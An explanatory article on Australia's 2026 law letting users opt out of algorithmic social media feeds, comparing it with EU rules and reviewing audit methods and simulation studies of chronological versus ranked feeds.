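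News reports described the plan in opposite ways. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, called it a plan to make algorithms opt-in. Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, described it as an opt-out and reported that most experts would have preferred algorithmic content to be opt-in. The plan as announced is closest to forced choice, but it leaves open which feed people get if they ignore the notification.

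That detail could matter more than the notification itself. If 40% of the users in the earlier example dismissed the notification and the rest chose as before, the share who ended up with the feed of followed accounts would depend on the fallback. It would be 36% if the ranked feed remained the fallback and 76% if the feed of followed accounts replaced it.

Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026 as part of a wider "digital duty of care" that requires online services to reduce foreseeable harms. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that the law takes effect in a year and that platforms will have to offer an easy-to-find switch that turns off algorithmic feeds. *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the minister can specify which services must offer the choice and how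 the controls work, and that the government is still consulting on those rules.

The maximum fine for breaching the duty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The percentage applies to companies with turnover above A$2.184 billion, so a company with turnover of A$100 billion could be fined up to A$5 billion. The government added the percentage, and a right for users to sue, to win the Greens' votes in the Senate.

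The European and Australian rules set the boundary differently. The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) defined a "recommender feature" as one that selects material using any information the service has associated with a user's account. Read literally, that includes the list of accounts the user follows. Parliament later amended the bill, so the final definition may differ.

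| Feed | Meets the EU's "not based on profiling" test? | A "recommender feature" in the Australian draft? | Fits the opt-out feed that Australia announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts, newest first | Yes | Yes, read literally | Yes |
| Popular posts, same for everyone | Yes | No | No |
| Followed accounts, ranked by predicted interest | No | Yes | Apparently |
| Recommended posts, ranked by predicted interest | No | Yes | No |

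The difference in the third row matters most in practice. The Australian announcement specifies whose posts appear in the feed but not their order, as GeekRadar notes. X's ranked Following tab might therefore satisfy Australia's rule without satisfying the EU's. If so, opting out in Australia would remove recommended posts, but software would still rank friends' posts.

The draft also required "user empowerment tools". Lander & Rogers' *Australia's digital duty of care reforms* describes these as ways for people to manage how design features work for them, such as control over the kind of content a service recommends. A topic control like Instagram's might count as one, although it wouldn't turn ranking off.

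### How to check compliance

An audit of these rules has to test whether the required option works as well as whether it appears in a menu. To check for profiling, researchers could create pairs of accounts that follow the same people and use one account in each pair to watch football videos for a week. They would then switch both accounts to the feed without profiling. If football posts ranked higher only for the account that had watched the videos, the platform would still be using that account's behaviour.

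To check whether a user's choice of feed lasts, researchers would need to reopen the app after an hour, a day and a month, and again after an update, on phones as well as in browsers. A single reset may be a software fault, but a fault would be a less plausible explanation if the app repeatedly returned to the ranked feed and never to the chronological one.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Outside researchers need their own access to check those audits, but *Counterfactual assessment* reports that platforms have restricted their research interfaces and that enforcement of the act's data-access rules has been slow. Australia's draft included a data-access scheme for approved researchers and defined "sock puppet identity", so its drafters evidently had audits with artificial accounts in mind.

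### Why a change for everyone may differ

An experiment that changes a few thousand people's feeds leaves the rest of the platform as it was, but a new default would change what creators post, whom people follow and how many people stay.

Creators would have a reason to post more often. Suppose a user follows ten accounts that each post once a day, and reads ten posts a day. If one account starts posting twice a day, its share of the feed rises from 10% to 18%. If the other nine do the same, each account's share returns to 10%, but the feed contains 20 posts a day and the user reads only half of them.

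Networks would change more slowly. People keep following many of the accounts they found through ranking, so a chronological feed would at first still reflect those earlier recommendations. Over several years, some of those accounts would stop posting and users would find replacements through reposts, searches and friends. The feed might look quite different after five years than after seven weeks. New creators would probably find it harder to gain followers, since ranking would no longer show their posts to strangers.

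The effect on use could be larger or smaller than experiments suggest. In Meta's 2020 experiment, people with chronological feeds spent about 21% less time on the platform while most of their friends carried on as usual. If everyone switched, there would also be fewer posts and replies to come back for. Suppose each 1% fall in other people's activity reduces a person's own use by 0.3%. The total fall, F, would then be

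F = 21% + 0.3 × F

F = 21% ÷ 0.7 = 30%

However, some participants in that experiment moved to TikTok and YouTube, whose recommendations had not changed. A rule covering every large platform would make leaving less attractive. It would also reduce the risk of changing first, since a company that gives up engagement when its rivals do not may lose users to them.

### A chronological feed for Italian Twitter

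*Counterfactual assessment* uses a model of Italian Twitter to simulate a chronological feed for between 10% and 100% of users. The data cover 2018 to 2022. Each month includes 75 to 90 politicians, parties and news outlets, plus about 7,400 to 9,400 users who regularly reposted them.

The model separates what people see from how they respond:

expected reposts = posts viewed × share of views from the account × chance of reposting what is viewed

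The number of posts a user views depends on how much they reposted in the previous month. In the ranked version, an account's share of those views depends on how often it posts and how popular it is with similar users. The chance that the user reposts a post depends on how many of that account's posts they reposted the month before.

For the chronological version, the researchers restricted each user to accounts they had reposted in the previous month, and divided the views among those accounts in proportion to how often each one posted. If a user had reposted only a newspaper that publishes 300 posts a month and a politician who publishes 100, the newspaper would supply 75% of the posts viewed. The researchers did not change the number of posts viewed or the chance of a repost.

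With everyone on the chronological feed, engagement fell by an average of 1.5 reposts per user per month, though it rose in about a third of months. The average loss is modest, since users in the data averaged roughly 11 to 52 reposts, depending on the month.

Attention spread more evenly in every simulation. The average gain was equivalent to each user spreading their reposts across about one more account. The model tends to shrink differences in this measure by almost half, so the real gain might be closer to two accounts. The audiences of different accounts also overlapped more. Modularity, which measures how sharply a network divides into separate clusters, fell by 0.11. Even with 10% of users on the chronological feed, modularity fell in 86% of simulations.

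The researchers also tested a ranking that gave less weight to similar users' tastes and to how often accounts posted. It increased engagement by 3.8 reposts per user, but its gains in diversity and overlap were about a tenth as large as those of the chronological feed.

These results depend heavily on the model's assumption that simulated users repost only accounts they had reposted the month before. Ranking therefore cannot broaden users' attention by introducing them to new accounts, as it can on real platforms. This favours the chronological feed on diversity.

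The assumption about viewing probably makes it look better on engagement too. If a user's 30 monthly reposts fell to 28.5, as in the average simulation, and the user also viewed 21% fewer posts, monthly reposts would drop to about 22.5.

Accounts in the model also post as often as they did in the real data, and one user's response doesn't affect another's. "Full coverage" therefore means everyone's feed changes for a month while creators, follows and viewing time stay the same. The simulation can show how millions of small changes in exposure might alter the shape of a debate, which no experiment on individuals has measured, but it can't show how people would adapt.

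### When architecture matters more than ranking

A platform's architecture determines which users, groups and pages can connect and where their posts can travel. In *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026) simulated four architectures, each with a chronological feed and with one that put the most reshared posts first. They predicted that ranking would matter most where the architecture least restricted where posts could go.

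Each simulation had about 10,000 users and 10,000 steps. At each step, one randomly chosen user might publish a post, or look through a feed of up to ten posts and reshare one. Users reshared only posts that met their own standard of quality, which the model scored from −1 to +1. The researchers ran each version ten times.

| Architecture | Posts seen by anyone, chronological | Posts seen by anyone, by popularity | Average quality seen, chronological | Average quality seen, by popularity |
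|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities (like Reddit) | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Friends, groups and pages (like Facebook) | 8.8% | 5.0% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Followed accounts (like Twitter) | 7.5% | 3.5% | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Everyone's posts reach everyone (like TikTok) | 16.9% | 0.2% | 0.38 | 0.03 |

On the Facebook and Twitter versions, a post spread only if several people judged it worth sharing, so popular posts were slightly better than average. On the TikTok version, every post went straight into every feed. The first few to gain reshares took the top places and kept them, whatever their quality. Average quality in this version ranged from −0.24 to +0.44 between runs, which suggests that posts reached the top by luck.

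Saeed and colleagues conclude that reforms aimed only at algorithms may be unnecessary on platforms like Reddit and insufficient on platforms like TikTok. The TikTok result depends on a rule that ranks posts by popularity without penalising older ones. Real platforms favour newer posts or filter out old ones, which would stop early popular posts from staying at the top indefinitely. The rule also shows everyone the same popular posts, whereas TikTok makes separate predictions for each viewer.

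The Reddit result is weak evidence about the real Reddit because the simulated feeds had too few posts for ranking to make much difference. With 10,000 users and 10,000 steps, the average user was active only once. The Reddit version had just 2,000 links between users and communities, so at least 8,000 users belonged to no community, and only about 36 posts per run reached anyone. On the real Reddit, members of busy communities have far more posts than they can read.

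The distinction between architecture and ranking is still useful for judging the Australian rule. A TikTok user who opts for followed accounts changes which posts are eligible and perhaps also their order. In the model, restricting the feed to followed accounts means moving from the TikTok version to the Twitter version, which raises average quality from 0.03 to 0.48 even if posts are still ranked by popularity. Switching to chronological order as well would lower it slightly, to 0.42. If real platforms behaved similarly, most of the benefit would come from limiting whose posts can appear in the feed.

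### The platforms' case and the regulators' case

According to Hutchinson, Meta and other companies argue that people say they want a feed without algorithms but use the app less when they get one. The 2020 experiment supports the claim about use, since people given a chronological feed spent less time on the app. The companies can also cite the blind test on Twitter, in which people wanted slightly more of the ranked posts, and the larger share of untrustworthy sources in Facebook's chronological feed, though the 2020 election measures make that figure less reliable.

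This evidence is relevant to what the default feed should be, but it is a much weaker argument against remembering a user's choice. A person who selects the chronological feed and dislikes it can switch back, so a lasting setting does users little harm even if most of them would be happier with ranking. To justify resetting the choice, companies would need to show that people often select the chronological feed by mistake or cannot work out how to switch back.

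Regulators can cite polls in which more people prefer chronological feeds than ranked ones, the extra anger and hostility in Twitter's ranked feed, and the change in political opinions when researchers turned X's ranking on. The Australian government also relies on a review of its earlier online safety law. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), the review found that Australians still face significant harm online and that the law had not kept pace. These findings support regulating platforms in general, but they don't show that ranked feeds cause the harm or that a feed of followed accounts would be safer.

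Anyone arguing for a chronological default also has to account for the experiments that turned ranking off and found no significant change in political attitudes. A government that promised less polarization within a few months would probably be disappointed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese instead presented the policy as "giving people control". That aim depends on users being able to find the setting and keep it, whether or not one feed is better than the other.

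Hutchinson suggests that Australia could serve as a trial for other countries. Platforms could randomly vary which option appears first in the notification. If the order changed some people's choices, researchers could use the random variation to estimate how the feed affected those people. Comparing people who choose followed accounts with people who choose recommendations would be misleading, because the two groups would already differ. Even with random ordering, researchers could not learn what happens when everyone switches, because Australian creators with large audiences abroad would still have good reason to post for ranked feeds.
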